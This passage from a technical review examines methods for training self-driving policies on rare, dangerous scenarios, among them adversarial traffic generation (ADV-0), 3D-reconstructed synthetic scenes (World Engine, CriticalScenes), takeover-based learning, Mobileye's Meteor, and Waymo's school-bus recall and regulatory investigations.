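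The same arithmetic raises doubts about whether the generated traffic is plausible. The preference updates use a τ of 0.05, so in the theoretical solution, 10 points of harm would multiply a trajectory's probability by e²⁰⁰. This would outweigh almost any low probability that the traffic model assigned to the movement. In practice, the original network's range of proposals and the small size of the updates probably keep ADV-0's traffic plausible.

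The adversary also needs to be updated as the policy improves. In an experiment with TD3, ADV-0's developers trained an adversary once against the untrained policy and then froze it. Policies that trained against this frozen adversary crashed in 37.8% of test scenarios, compared with 34.4% after training on recorded traffic alone, so an adversary specialised in an untrained policy's mistakes can evidently be worse than none. When the developers kept updating the adversary, the crash rate was 25.5%. Developers can also train against several different adversaries at once, so that no single type of attack dominates.

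### What the generalisation theorem guarantees

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* includes a theorem that links performance against the adversary to performance in real traffic:

real return ≥ return against the adversary − [√2 × γ/(1 − γ)] × V_max × √KL

V_max is an upper limit on the return, γ is the discount factor, and KL is the average divergence of the adversary from the traffic model. The experiments use γ = 0.99, so the factor in square brackets is 140.

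If returns cannot be negative, the theorem is informative only when the penalty is smaller than V_max, because a larger penalty makes the guaranteed minimum negative. The square root of the KL divergence must then be below 1/140, so the divergence itself must be below about 0.00005. In the earlier example, an adversary this weak could raise the frequency of sharp cut-ins from 1% to only about 1.1%.

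ADV-0's policies can get negative returns because of the crash penalty, but allowing for this raises the limit on the divergence only to about 0.0002. The ADV-0 paper reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps. It does not define the term, but if it is the divergence in the theorem, the theorem's penalty is about 73 times V_max.

The theorem limits how misleading training in altered traffic can be, but even a tighter formula would give no reason to alter the traffic. The proof assumes that the model of ordinary traffic closely matches real traffic. Under that assumption, the guarantee for a given policy is strongest without an adversary, because an adversary lowers the return and raises the penalty, which is otherwise zero.

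The bound also applies to the average return, so even a version tight enough to be useful would allow rare, serious crashes. A companion theorem bounds the expected safety cost instead, but its penalty is just as large relative to the largest possible cost.

The assumption about real traffic is also doubtful. The traffic model learned from recordings, and each attack moves one car along a fixed path. On a road, several drivers may make mistakes at once, and they react to the vehicle in front of them. The developers acknowledge that the assumption is strong and excludes events outside the model's range. A guarantee would be most valuable for such events, for example when a wheel comes off a lorry.

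Another theorem shows that the two sides converge to an equilibrium if every update is exact and the KL penalty is part of the value that both sides optimise. The actual program uses approximate updates and leaves the penalty out of the policy's reward, so the case for ADV-0 depends on its test results.

### Unavoidable crashes and excessive caution

An attack can be plausible and still leave the policy no way to avoid a crash. If a car swerves in and stops 10 metres ahead of a policy travelling at 15 m/s, the policy would need 14 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Real drivers occasionally cause such crashes, so a penalty for implausible behaviour makes them rarer in the generated traffic but doesn't exclude them. An adversary that minimises the policy's return is rewarded for causing them.

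Developers could reward the adversary for regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the driving policy's return. The adversary then gets no reward for an unavoidable crash, but regret is hard to estimate. ADV-0 bases the adversary's reward on the driving policy's return instead. Developers could also give a planner advance knowledge of the attacking car's path and discard any attack that this planner can't escape.

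A third remedy is to keep these scenarios and reward the policy for a milder crash. ADV-0's reward function deducts 10 points for a collision at any impact speed and adds points for speed and progress until then, so it gives the policy no incentive to brake when a crash is unavoidable.

Like oversampling, adversarial training can make a policy too cautious. To counter this, VILTA alternates attacks with ordinary traffic, and ADV-0 rewards progress and speed. In ADV-0's tests on recorded traffic, route completion was 74% after adversarial training, compared with 69% after training on recordings. This gives no sign that the policies simply stopped moving, but it doesn't rule out slower driving, because a crash ends the drive and a policy that crashes less will complete more of its route even if it drives more slowly. Speed is a more direct measure of caution, and PlanTF and another planner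 both deviated more from their target speed after further training with ADV-0. ADV-0 describes this as trading efficiency for safety.

### Whether strong policies would gain as much

Even after training with ADV-0, the policies crashed in about one in six recorded nine-second scenarios, or about once per minute of driving. The scenarios were chosen for their interactions and are harder than average driving, but the imitation policy of Bronstein and colleagues crashed in only 1.5% of ten-second segments.

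Part of this weakness may come from the policies' limited sensing rather than from the rarity of the events. The policies sense their surroundings through 30 simulated laser beams. If the beams are spread evenly around the car, neighbouring beams are about 4 metres apart at a distance of 20 metres. A car seen from behind can fit between them, and training against an adversary cannot teach a policy to avoid a car it does not detect.

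The policies also trained on only 400 scenarios, so an adversary may help mainly by adding variety. The results fit this explanation. ADV-0 reduced crashes by about as much on recorded traffic (24%) as on average over all five tests (25%), whereas the gain should have been larger in altered traffic if the policies had learned skills specific to dangerous encounters. The poorer results at τ = 5 suggest that the choice of attack also matters. A comparison with policies trained on thousands of ordinary recordings would better separate its effect from that of variety.

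A policy that crashes once in 10,000 scenarios would give the adversary fewer mistakes to exploit within plausible behaviour, so a larger share of the crashes it caused would be ones no driver could avoid. Estimating which crashes are avoidable would then matter much more than it does for the policies in these experiments.

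## Post-training camera-based models on synthetic hard scenes

Most of the policies described so far receive a list of road users with their positions and speeds, so a program can stage a cut-in just by changing one car's coordinates. A policy that drives from camera images needs a picture of the cut-in from each of its cameras. The developer has to render these pictures, because the recorded ones become incorrect as soon as any vehicle, including the policy's own, departs from the recording.

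Developers usually introduce these rendered scenes in post-training, which *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) defines as any refinement of a policy after its initial training on expert demonstrations.

### From a recording to an altered scene

Simulators such as CARLA render their scenes with a game engine, which gives full control over the traffic but produces images that do not look like real camera images. The alternative is to reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D and alter the reconstruction. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in five steps.

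1. They run a trained policy on its own training recordings in a simple simulator that represents road users as boxes. If the planned path hits another road user or leaves the road, they keep the scene.
2. They reconstruct about 11 seconds around that moment from the camera images and lidar measurements.
3. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic trajectories step by step, generates new movements for the surrounding traffic. In some variants, each nearby vehicle's destination shifts by up to a metre. In others, one of the three cars nearest to the policy's car gets a destination within a metre or two of where the policy's car is heading, which makes a conflict likely.
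4. As the policy drives through the altered scene, the program renders what its cameras would see.
5. The policy learns from these drives by reinforcement learning, mixed with recorded driving. A penalty for departing from the original policy limits forgetting.

The reconstruction uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured ellipsoids. Each has a position, size, orientation and opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. The program renders an image by projecting the ellipsoids onto it and blending them from front to back. If the nearest ellipsoid at some pixel has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the colour there. The next one behind it, with an opacity of 0.5, supplies half of the remaining 40%. The program fits the scene by adjusting the ellipsoids until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

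The method suits this task because each vehicle has its own set of ellipsoids, so moving that set moves the car without changing the street behind it. But the program can only fit what the cameras captured. If they recorded a parked car only from behind, its front will be badly formed when a new trajectory turns it towards the policy's car. Li and colleagues also report that image quality declines as the policy's car moves away from the recorded path, as it does when the policy swerves.

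### World Engine on nuPlan recordings

Li and colleagues first trained a policy by imitation on about 51,600 scenes from the tenth of nuPlan that has camera recordings. The policy failed in 5,340 of them. These scenes make up 10% of the data, so "difficult for this policy" describes them better than "rare", although Li and colleagues call them long-tail events. They generated 31,508 training frames from these scenes.

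The main test used 288 failure-prone scenes from separate recordings. Each scene lasted four seconds and had reactive IDM traffic. The policy succeeded if it neither collided nor left the road. The table compares several kinds of further training. Driving scores run from 0 to 100. Open-loop scores come from recorded images and closed-loop results from rendered ones.

| Further training | Open-loop score, common scenes | Open-loop score, hard scenes | Closed-loop success, hard scenes | Closed-loop progress, hard scenes |
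|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Imitation on hard recordings | 87.5 | 52.6 | 74.5% | 47.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on common recordings | 87.7 | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard recordings | 88.5 | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Rendered replays of hard scenes | 82.6 | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Policy's own drives, traffic not altered by the diffusion model | 88.5 | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 |
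| Full World Engine | 89.0 | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The full system raised success from 73.66% to 88.89%, cutting failures by 58%. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap this large across 288 scenes, but the figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. Progress was almost the same before and after, so the policy did not become safer by driving shorter distances.

Testing on scenes chosen because one policy failed them can make any other policy look better, as with Test14-hard. That bias does not seem to explain this result. It should also have raised the scores of the policies retrained on recordings, but their closed-loop success stayed about the same or fell.

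Rendered replays achieved nearly the same success, 87.2%, but the policy covered much less ground. The reward helps explain how this can happen:

reward = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each item lies between 0 and 1. A car that stops safely and smoothly makes no progress but still earns 7/12 of the maximum. Compared with training in unaltered traffic, training in altered traffic raised success by 11 percentage points but lowered progress by 9 points.

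This reward uses almost the same formula as the driving score in the table. The original policy learned to imitate people, whereas the reinforcement learning policies learned to maximise something close to the test score, so part of their higher scores reflects the change of objective. The training doesn't appear to have made ordinary driving worse, since the score on common scenes rose by 3 points, but that result is open-loop. Li and colleagues ran the closed-loop test only on the hard scenes.

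They validated a single round of post-training. When they repeated the process, the policy tended to become unstable. They think a network of 58 million parameters may be too small to absorb more corrections. This is a serious limitation for a method that depends on finding the current policy's failures.

### Equivalent to 14 times more data?

Li and colleagues found that a policy post-trained with World Engine did better in closed-loop tests than one pre-trained on 103,000 scenes, twice as many as the first policy had seen in pre-training. The project page and a caption in the paper equate the gain with about 14 times more pre-training data, while the paper's text puts it at about ten times. Both figures are extrapolations, because no policy in the comparison was trained on more than 103,000 scenes, and 14 times the original data would be about 700,000.

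An extrapolation this long depends heavily on the assumed trend. If each doubling of the data adds 4 percentage points to the success rate, a gain of 15.2 points takes about 14 times as much data, but at 3 points per doubling it takes about 34 times as much. Li and colleagues report that gains on hard scenes level off as data grows. If they level off completely, no amount of recorded driving would match World Engine, and the multiple would be meaningless. The policies on the curve were also trained only by imitation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of synthetic scenes from the effect of the reward.

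### Huawei's production system

Li and colleagues also applied World Engine to Huawei's driving system, which runs on more than a million vehicles. They started with a policy trained on about 80,000 hours of driving, then post-trained it on 1 million generated clips and 5 million clips of common driving. They reported the following reductions in failures.

| Test set | Cases | Failure | Reduction |
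|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at intersections | 24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Cut-in collisions | 45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Dangerously short time to collision | 13.4% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving road users | 13.2% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with stationary objects | 20.0% |

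All of these figures come from simulation. The policy ran on the computer that Huawei installs in its cars, but the computer received rendered sensor data. The project page labels the 45.5% reduction as a simulation result but presents it as applying to collisions in general, when it applies only to cut-ins. In common driving, the reductions were less than half as large.

The percentages are also hard to interpret without the number of collisions behind them. A 45.5% reduction in cut-in collisions could easily be chance if they fell from 11 to 6, but not if they fell from 110 to 60. The consistency across six measures makes a real improvement more likely. Collisions in common driving fell as well, which is encouraging, though even these cases were selected to be eventful and contain no long stretches of cruising.

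Li and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic model does not yet reproduce the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists well, which is consistent with the smaller gain for these road users. They also note that the Huawei policy improved even though it failed in a much smaller share of its training scenes than the nuPlan policy did. This is some of the best evidence so far that a strong policy can gain from a curriculum of its own failures.

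In a separate road test of about 200 km in Shanghai, the post-trained policy needed no interventions and the original policy needed one, after it failed to slow for a car merging into its lane. A policy that averages one intervention per 200 km would still have a 37% chance of completing such a test with none, so the test cannot show which policy is safer.

### CriticalScenes

World Engine can only work with dangers that resemble something in its recordings. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) instead creates a collision course in an ordinary scene. It picks a point on the recorded car's future path and plans a route that brings another car there at the same moment. It chooses a car that the cameras recorded from suitable angles, so that its reconstruction will look right from the new viewpoint. It then computes how the recorded car can avoid the collision by swerving or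 braking, and the policy learns to imitate this.

Theocharous and colleagues reconstructed 53 nuScenes scenes. Of 1,060 attempted collision courses, 979 were physically feasible. They chose 259 of these for rendering and accepted 188 after quality checks. Reconstructing a scene took about an hour, but each additional scenario in that scene took less than three minutes.

They trained two camera-based planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on a mixture of 100 real scenes and 100 generated ones. In both planners they froze the parts that detect objects, so that only motion prediction and planning could change. SparseDrive plans by choosing from a fixed set of typical paths and refining its choice. They added nine evasive paths, taken from the generated swerves, to its original 18.

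They then tested ordinary and critical driving separately. The open-loop tests used the standard nuScenes validation set and 20 generated scenes from locations that the planners had not trained on. The closed-loop test was NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that reconstructs nuScenes scenes and puts another car on a collision course with the one the policy is driving. NeuroNCAP's rendering software is different from the software used to render the training scenes. Each version of each planner drove 2,000 runs.

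| Measure | UniAD, before | UniAD, after | SparseDrive, before | SparseDrive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical scenes: planned collisions at 3 seconds | 9.64% | 3.63% | 10.82% | 7.69% |
| Ordinary scenes: planned collisions at 3 seconds | 1.01% | 0.96% | 0.23% | 0.34% |
| Ordinary scenes: distance from human path at 3 seconds | 1.77 m | 1.73 m | 0.95 m | 1.62 m |
| NeuroNCAP: all collisions | 66.7% | 65.2% | 52.7% | 28.2% |
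| NeuroNCAP: oncoming car | 90.2% | 94.0% | 69.0% | 50.6% |
| NeuroNCAP: stationary car | 33.1% | 23.1% | 56.3% | 19.7% |
| NeuroNCAP: car from the side | 76.8% | 78.4% | 32.8% | 14.4% |

Post-training hardly changed UniAD's plans for ordinary scenes. Its planned collisions in critical scenes fell by more than half, but in closed loop it crashed almost as often as before. SparseDrive improved less in the open-loop critical test but nearly halved its closed-loop collisions. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the added evasive paths made the new behaviour easier for SparseDrive to learn, though they did not test this. Adding the paths without training raised collisions to 57.0%, so the paths alone do not explain the gain.

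SparseDrive's improvement came with worse planning in ordinary scenes. Its plans ended 70% further from the human path, and planned collisions at three seconds rose by about half, although they remained rare. The test is open-loop, so it does not show whether the planner would crash more often in ordinary traffic.

SparseDrive's closed-loop results were best after the second of five epochs (passes through the training data) and then got worse, plausibly because it trained repeatedly on 3,789 generated frames from only 39 locations. Theocharous and colleagues report results for the second-epoch version. NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test they describe, and if they used it to choose the epoch, the 28.2% somewhat overstates the model's performance.

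The 2,000 runs are also less informative than 2,000 independent runs would be, because they are 100 random variations of each of 20 setups, and variations of one setup tend to end alike. UniAD's change of 1.5 points is therefore no evidence of improvement. SparseDrive's change of 24.5 points, with gains against all three kinds of threat, is much more convincing, though a comparison with a planner trained for the same time on real scenes alone would make it stronger.

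### Learning from takeovers

Developers can also find hard scenes by letting a supervisor take control whenever the policy drives badly. Each takeover shows where the current policy fails, so developers don't need a difficulty score, and the supervisor's driving demonstrates what to do instead.

In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used human takeovers to train a driving policy. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text as input and produces a verbal description of the scene and a driving decision. When it crashed or got stuck in simulation, they replayed the scene to a driver wearing a virtual reality headset, who took over when the situation became dangerous. They then trained the policy to prefer the driver's action to its own, using the same kind of preference loss that ADV-0 uses for its adversary.

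The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on Dev10, a small subset of the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive, which tests interactive driving scenarios. If Dev10 has ten routes, as its name suggests, this is a rise from two routes to five, which could be chance. Fang and colleagues also report beating the best earlier method by 15 percentage points. However, they mark only their own model and two others as tested on Dev10, so the earlier method does not appear to have been tested on the same set of routes.

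In *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program with access to the simulator's exact data about the surroundings supervises the policy. It takes over for 2.5 seconds if the policy fails to slow behind another car, is about to collide, or gets stuck. Demonstrations that begin at the takeover show how to escape from danger but not how to avoid it, so Gao and colleagues also use the second before each takeover. That second includes no correct steering or braking for the model to copy, so they train it to produce a verbal warning, which then influences its driving. A final stage of reinforcement learning replays the takeover scenes with road users represented as boxes, without rendering new images.

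Over three rounds, the success rate on Bench2Drive's 220 routes rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose from 84.8 to 89.7. In the first round, takeover data alone produced nearly all of the gain in success. The warnings and the reinforcement learning mainly increased the average time to collision.

Training worked best with 20% takeover data and 80% ordinary training data. Results got steadily worse as the takeover share rose above 20%, and were worst with takeovers alone. The Waymo studies also found that policies needed some ordinary driving. Huawei's mixture has a similar proportion, with one generated clip in six.

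The result comes from a program that takes over consistently, so it does not show that takeovers by human safety drivers would work as well. People intervene late or out of nervousness, and they cannot see the simulator's exact data. Fang and colleagues observed that their drivers were cautious and think this lowered their policy's efficiency scores.

### What the camera benchmarks can show

NeuroNCAP tests whether a policy can avoid an imminent collision using only camera images. Every scenario contains a threat, so the test cannot show whether a policy brakes or swerves without reason.

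In NAVSIM, a benchmark based on nuPlan recordings, a policy plans four seconds of driving from real camera images. The benchmark then simulates that plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The open-loop scores in the World Engine table come from this method. The policy sees no new images during the four seconds, so the score does not measure whether it would correct an error. NAVSIM's hard split partly addresses this with a second stage, in which the policy plans again from images rendered in advance around places its first plan might have led to. This tests recovery from small errors with much less computation than a full simulation, but it does not test long interactions with other drivers.

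Waymo's end-to-end long-tail set contains recordings of unusual events. Human raters scored possible paths for each event, and a policy does well if its plan is close to a path they rated highly. Because the images are real, the set can include hazards that nobody has modelled in a simulator, and rendering flaws cannot affect the result. But the test is open-loop, so it measures whether people approve of a plan, not whether the car would get through the event.

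### Learning to recognise rendering instead of danger

Rendered images have flaws, such as blurred edges, missing patches or a car whose lighting does not match the street. If every dangerous scene in the training set is rendered and every ordinary scene is real, these flaws predict danger perfectly, and a policy could learn to brake or swerve whenever an image looks rendered. That policy would do well in a simulator with similar flaws but fail to react when a real car cuts in.

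The training set of Theocharous and colleagues has this pattern, with 100 real ordinary scenes and 100 rendered critical ones. They repaired the images with a second network and checked that the planners could detect the inserted cars. SparseDrive detected them in 99.5% of cases at 5 to 15 metres, but in only 71.8% at 25 to 35 metres. The swerves that the planners imitate begin about 25 metres before the conflict. A planner that has to start swerving before it reliably detects the other car may be more likely to rely on some other cue.

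SparseDrive's improvement in NeuroNCAP shows that the planner did not rely only on flaws peculiar to the training renderer, because NeuroNCAP uses a different one. But NeuroNCAP's scenes are also rendered and also all dangerous, so a planner that reacts to flaws common to both renderers would do well there too.

World Engine offers a more direct comparison, because its open-loop test uses real images. On hard scenes, the full system scored 59.8, and reinforcement learning on hard recordings scored 59.2, so the synthetic scenes added almost nothing. In the rendered closed-loop test, the full system succeeded in 88.9% of scenes and the other policy in 73.4%. The advantage of synthetic training therefore appeared almost entirely in rendered images. This could mean that practice in simulation taught the policy to correct its course as a scene develops, which an open-loop test cannot measure,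 or that the policy merely adapted to the simulator.

Reinforcement learning gives some protection against the crudest false cue, because a policy that brakes at every rendered image loses the reward for progress. World Engine's policy did not lose progress in its rendered test. Imitation of evasive manoeuvres offers no such protection unless the developer also renders harmless scenes. The problem hardly arises in Gao and colleagues' work, because CARLA renders both the ordinary and the dangerous images, but their policy was never trained on images of real streets.

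Developers could test for false cues by rendering an ordinary recording without changing anything in it. A policy that brakes in the rendered copy but not in the original is reacting to the rendering. Developers could also add harmless rendered scenes to the training data, such as one where a reconstructed car approaches and then turns away, so that rendering no longer predicts danger.

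## Evidence from test tracks and public roads

In public-road tests, the other drivers are real people, and a policy can't recognize a dangerous scene by its rendering flaws, as it might in simulation. Few studies of hard-case training include such tests, and Huawei's 200 km drive in Shanghai was too short to show which of two policies performed better. Two larger sources of road evidence are Mobileye's description of how it finds and corrects failures, and the US road-safety regulator's files on Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. Neither includes a controlled comparison, on a track or on the road, of policies that differ only in how much hard driving they trained on.

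### From a road failure to a new release

A company with many vehicles on the road can turn a failure into training data. The process usually has six steps.

1. Detect an event, such as a crash, a hard stop, a takeover by a safety driver or a traffic citation.
2. Search the fleet's recordings for similar situations.
3. Add those recordings to the training set, and generate variations if there are too few.
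4. Retrain the policy.
5. Run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles a library of scenarios that the old version handled.
6. Release the new version, usually to part of the fleet first, and watch for the same failure.

Detection can miss failures that look uneventful from inside the car. A vehicle that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus does not brake hard or hit anything, so a trigger based on braking or impacts won't record it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that cameras on the buses recorded these violations in Austin, Texas. Regression tests have a similar gap because they check only the situations that someone has added to the test library.

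### Mobileye's Meteor

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has published a detailed account of how it uses its tool Meteor to search for similar cases and build training sets from them. These are the developer's claims about its own tool, and the account includes no measured results.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Driving The Long Tail* that adding ordinary data reduces loss slowly. In their model, the loss is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of training examples and α is usually below 0.1. At α = 0.1, doubling the data reduces the loss by about 7%, and getting from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data. They attribute the low exponent to the long tail of rare scenarios combined with uncertainty about the right action. If the i-th most common scenario has a probability proportional to i^(−β), they derive α = (β − 1)/(2β), which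 is 0.1 when β is 1.25. The 10⁴⁰ figure is best read as an illustration, because it is correct only if the exponent never changes and relevant to safety only if the training loss measures safety directly.

They also argue that the average loss hides systematic failures. Suppose a system always fails when a motorcyclist is lying in the road. This adds almost nothing to the average loss because it is so rare, but the failure will recur every time the situation does. Boosting, an older method that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong, would emphasise such a case. However, it also emphasises mislabelled examples, and it can't supply variations that the training set lacks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore look for the worst kind of scenario instead of the worst single example:

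minimise over θ: max over s: average of ℓ(θ, x) over examples x from G(s)

Here s is a kind of scenario that Meteor can describe in words, and G(s) is a source of variations on it. Group DRO has the same form but needs developers to define the groups in advance. Meteor tries to find them automatically:

1. A vision-language model indexes millions of hours of driving. It writes about 120 words on each clip and scores the clip for visibility, rarity and complexity. Embeddings of clips, frames and single objects make it possible to search by similarity.
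2. Meteor examines a training example that the current model got wrong and proposes a cause. In the published example, the model underrates pedestrians when clothing or an object in front hides their legs or head.
3. It turns this hypothesis into search queries, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
4. It runs the current model on the best matches. If the loss is significantly worse than average, it accepts the hypothesis.
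5. It passes the accepted examples to the model for training.

When there are too few recordings, a second tool called Genario generates synthetic ones. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes how Genario varies the light, weather, road layout and position of obstacles in a scene. Meteor leaves out "black swan" events, combinations of conditions so unusual that the developers don't expect them to recur.

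The test in step 4 confirms that a class of examples is hard, but not that Meteor has found the reason. Almost any detector does worse on half-hidden pedestrians than on average, so a better control would be equally hidden pedestrians whose legs are visible. Knowing the reason matters most for synthetic data, because if the real problem is low contrast, generating more people without visible legs may not help.

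Averaging over many examples protects the method from occasional labelling errors, but not from systematic ones. If the automatic labels consistently miss people in long coats, a model that correctly detects those people will appear to fail every time. The objective also doesn't account for how often a case occurs. An aeroplane on the road, one of the cases Meteor found, counts as much as a double-parked van, so developers would still need some weighting to protect ordinary driving.

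The worked examples in the two Mobileye posts are about detecting pedestrians and obstacles. A policy can detect a pedestrian correctly and still turn at the wrong moment, and neither post shows Meteor correcting that kind of decision. The posts also don't cover regression tests, the release process, or failure rates before and after training. Mobileye's method for finding weaknesses is plausible, but the company has given no evidence yet that the method has made its vehicles safer.

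### Waymo and the stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Waymo in October 2025 because of an incident in Atlanta the month before, described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A Waymo car with no safety operator aboard stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm.

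Waymo explained the cause in the defect report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

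The defect came from a conflict between two priorities, and a change elsewhere in the software exposed it. A closed-loop regression test with stopped buses might have caught it. A shortage of examples is an unlikely cause. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Blad, said the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week. If "thousands" means 3,000, that is one encounter about every 670 miles, which is uncommon for a single car but gives the fleet plenty of recordings.

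Waymo describes the detection and release steps that Mobileye leaves out. Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the behaviour and wrote a fix. Waymo validated the fix, began installing it on 5 November and finished on 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

With the fix, the software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus. The same release also changed its behaviour around buses in other ways, which Waymo did not specify. In its recall report, Waymo does not specify whether engineers made these changes by rewriting a rule, adjusting a penalty or retraining a network on selected recordings.

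### Whether the violations stopped

In October 2025, Waymo told Insurance Journal (2025) that it had already improved how its cars handle school buses and would add more improvements in its next release. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

The Austin school district continued to record violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cites 19 incidents listed in the district's letter. CBS News reported the next total, followed by The Independent in *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* and School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

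| Date | Violations in Austin since the school year began |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 |
| 19 December 2025 | at least 22 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 |

Blad gives a slightly different count of 23 in late January. The district complained that five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place. But the installation took until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

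Violations continued after the update, so it did not solve the whole problem, but it is unclear whether the update helped. The district recorded 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks of school, then five more in about five weeks of school, excluding Thanksgiving and the winter break. If the rate had not changed, about seven would be expected in those five weeks, and a count of five or fewer would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The number of Waymo cars near Austin's buses may also have changed between the two periods.

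Some of the violations probably had a different cause from the one in the recall. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, which leaves out at least seven of Austin's 19 incidents. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all, but the recall describes cars that slow or stop and then move off too soon. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May 2025, and any from May would predate the software release that Waymo blames.

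In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports the regulator's finding that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The defective release was in wide use for only about two months, so a longer period after the fix could include most of the incidents even if the weekly rate fell.

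Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) describes a further violation on 25 March, which is consistent with that statement. A long period without citations is encouraging, but it includes the summer holidays, and citations undercount violations if cameras miss some.

### Whether Waymo collected targeted data

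In early December 2025, the Austin school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers so it could collect data on school buses. Waymo brought two cars, and the session lasted four hours. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company describes a joint "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and says it was reviewing what it had learned.

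This session was the closest thing to a track test in the case. A closed site lets engineers vary the bus, its lights and the car's approach without endangering children, but a short session cannot show that a rare failure has been fixed. If the two cars completed 200 encounters and the software failed in one encounter in 1,000, engineers would have had an 82% chance of seeing no failures.

The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. Both these violations and the later absence of citations are weak evidence about whether targeted training works, because Waymo has not disclosed whether it trained on the data or when any resulting software reached the cars.

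One violation shows how a failure can occur outside the driving policy. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

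More training on school buses might have prevented the violation by letting the software decide without remote help, but it would not have corrected the assistant's answer. A better display for the assistant or a rule to wait for a second opinion could also have prevented the violation. Any count of violations therefore depends on the driving policy, the remote staff and the rules that connect them.

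NHTSA requested some of the missing information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including the number of stopped school buses each vehicle has encountered, every relevant design change since March 2020 and the role of remote assistance. The encounter counts would make it possible to calculate violation rates. But NHTSA did not ask specifically about training data, and the public record of the case is not enough to determine whether training on hard cases worked.

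### Why fleet crash rates cannot isolate a curriculum

Waymo responds to questions about school buses partly by citing its overall safety record. It told CBS News that its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians. These figures compare a whole taxi service with human driving. Measuring the effect of a training curriculum would require comparing the service with the same service trained differently.

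A fall in the crash rate from one year to the next doesn't provide that comparison, because too much changes at once. In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's response, set out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), included all of the following:

- It restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes.
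- It updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow down when the car may be in one.
- It improved the response to emergency vehicles in those zones.
- It changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction.
- It gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

If the cars now stay out of construction zones, any of these changes could be the reason. Even the improved recognition might come from new training data, a larger network or a hand-written rule.

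A developer can also reduce crashes by avoiding hard situations. After Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Suppose bad weather accounts for 2% of a fleet's miles and 10% of its crashes. If the fleet stops driving in bad weather, its crash rate falls by about 8% even though the policy is unchanged. Expanding into busier cities can raise the crash rate and hide a real improvement in the policy. New sensors can also affect the crash rate, because they change what the policy can detect.

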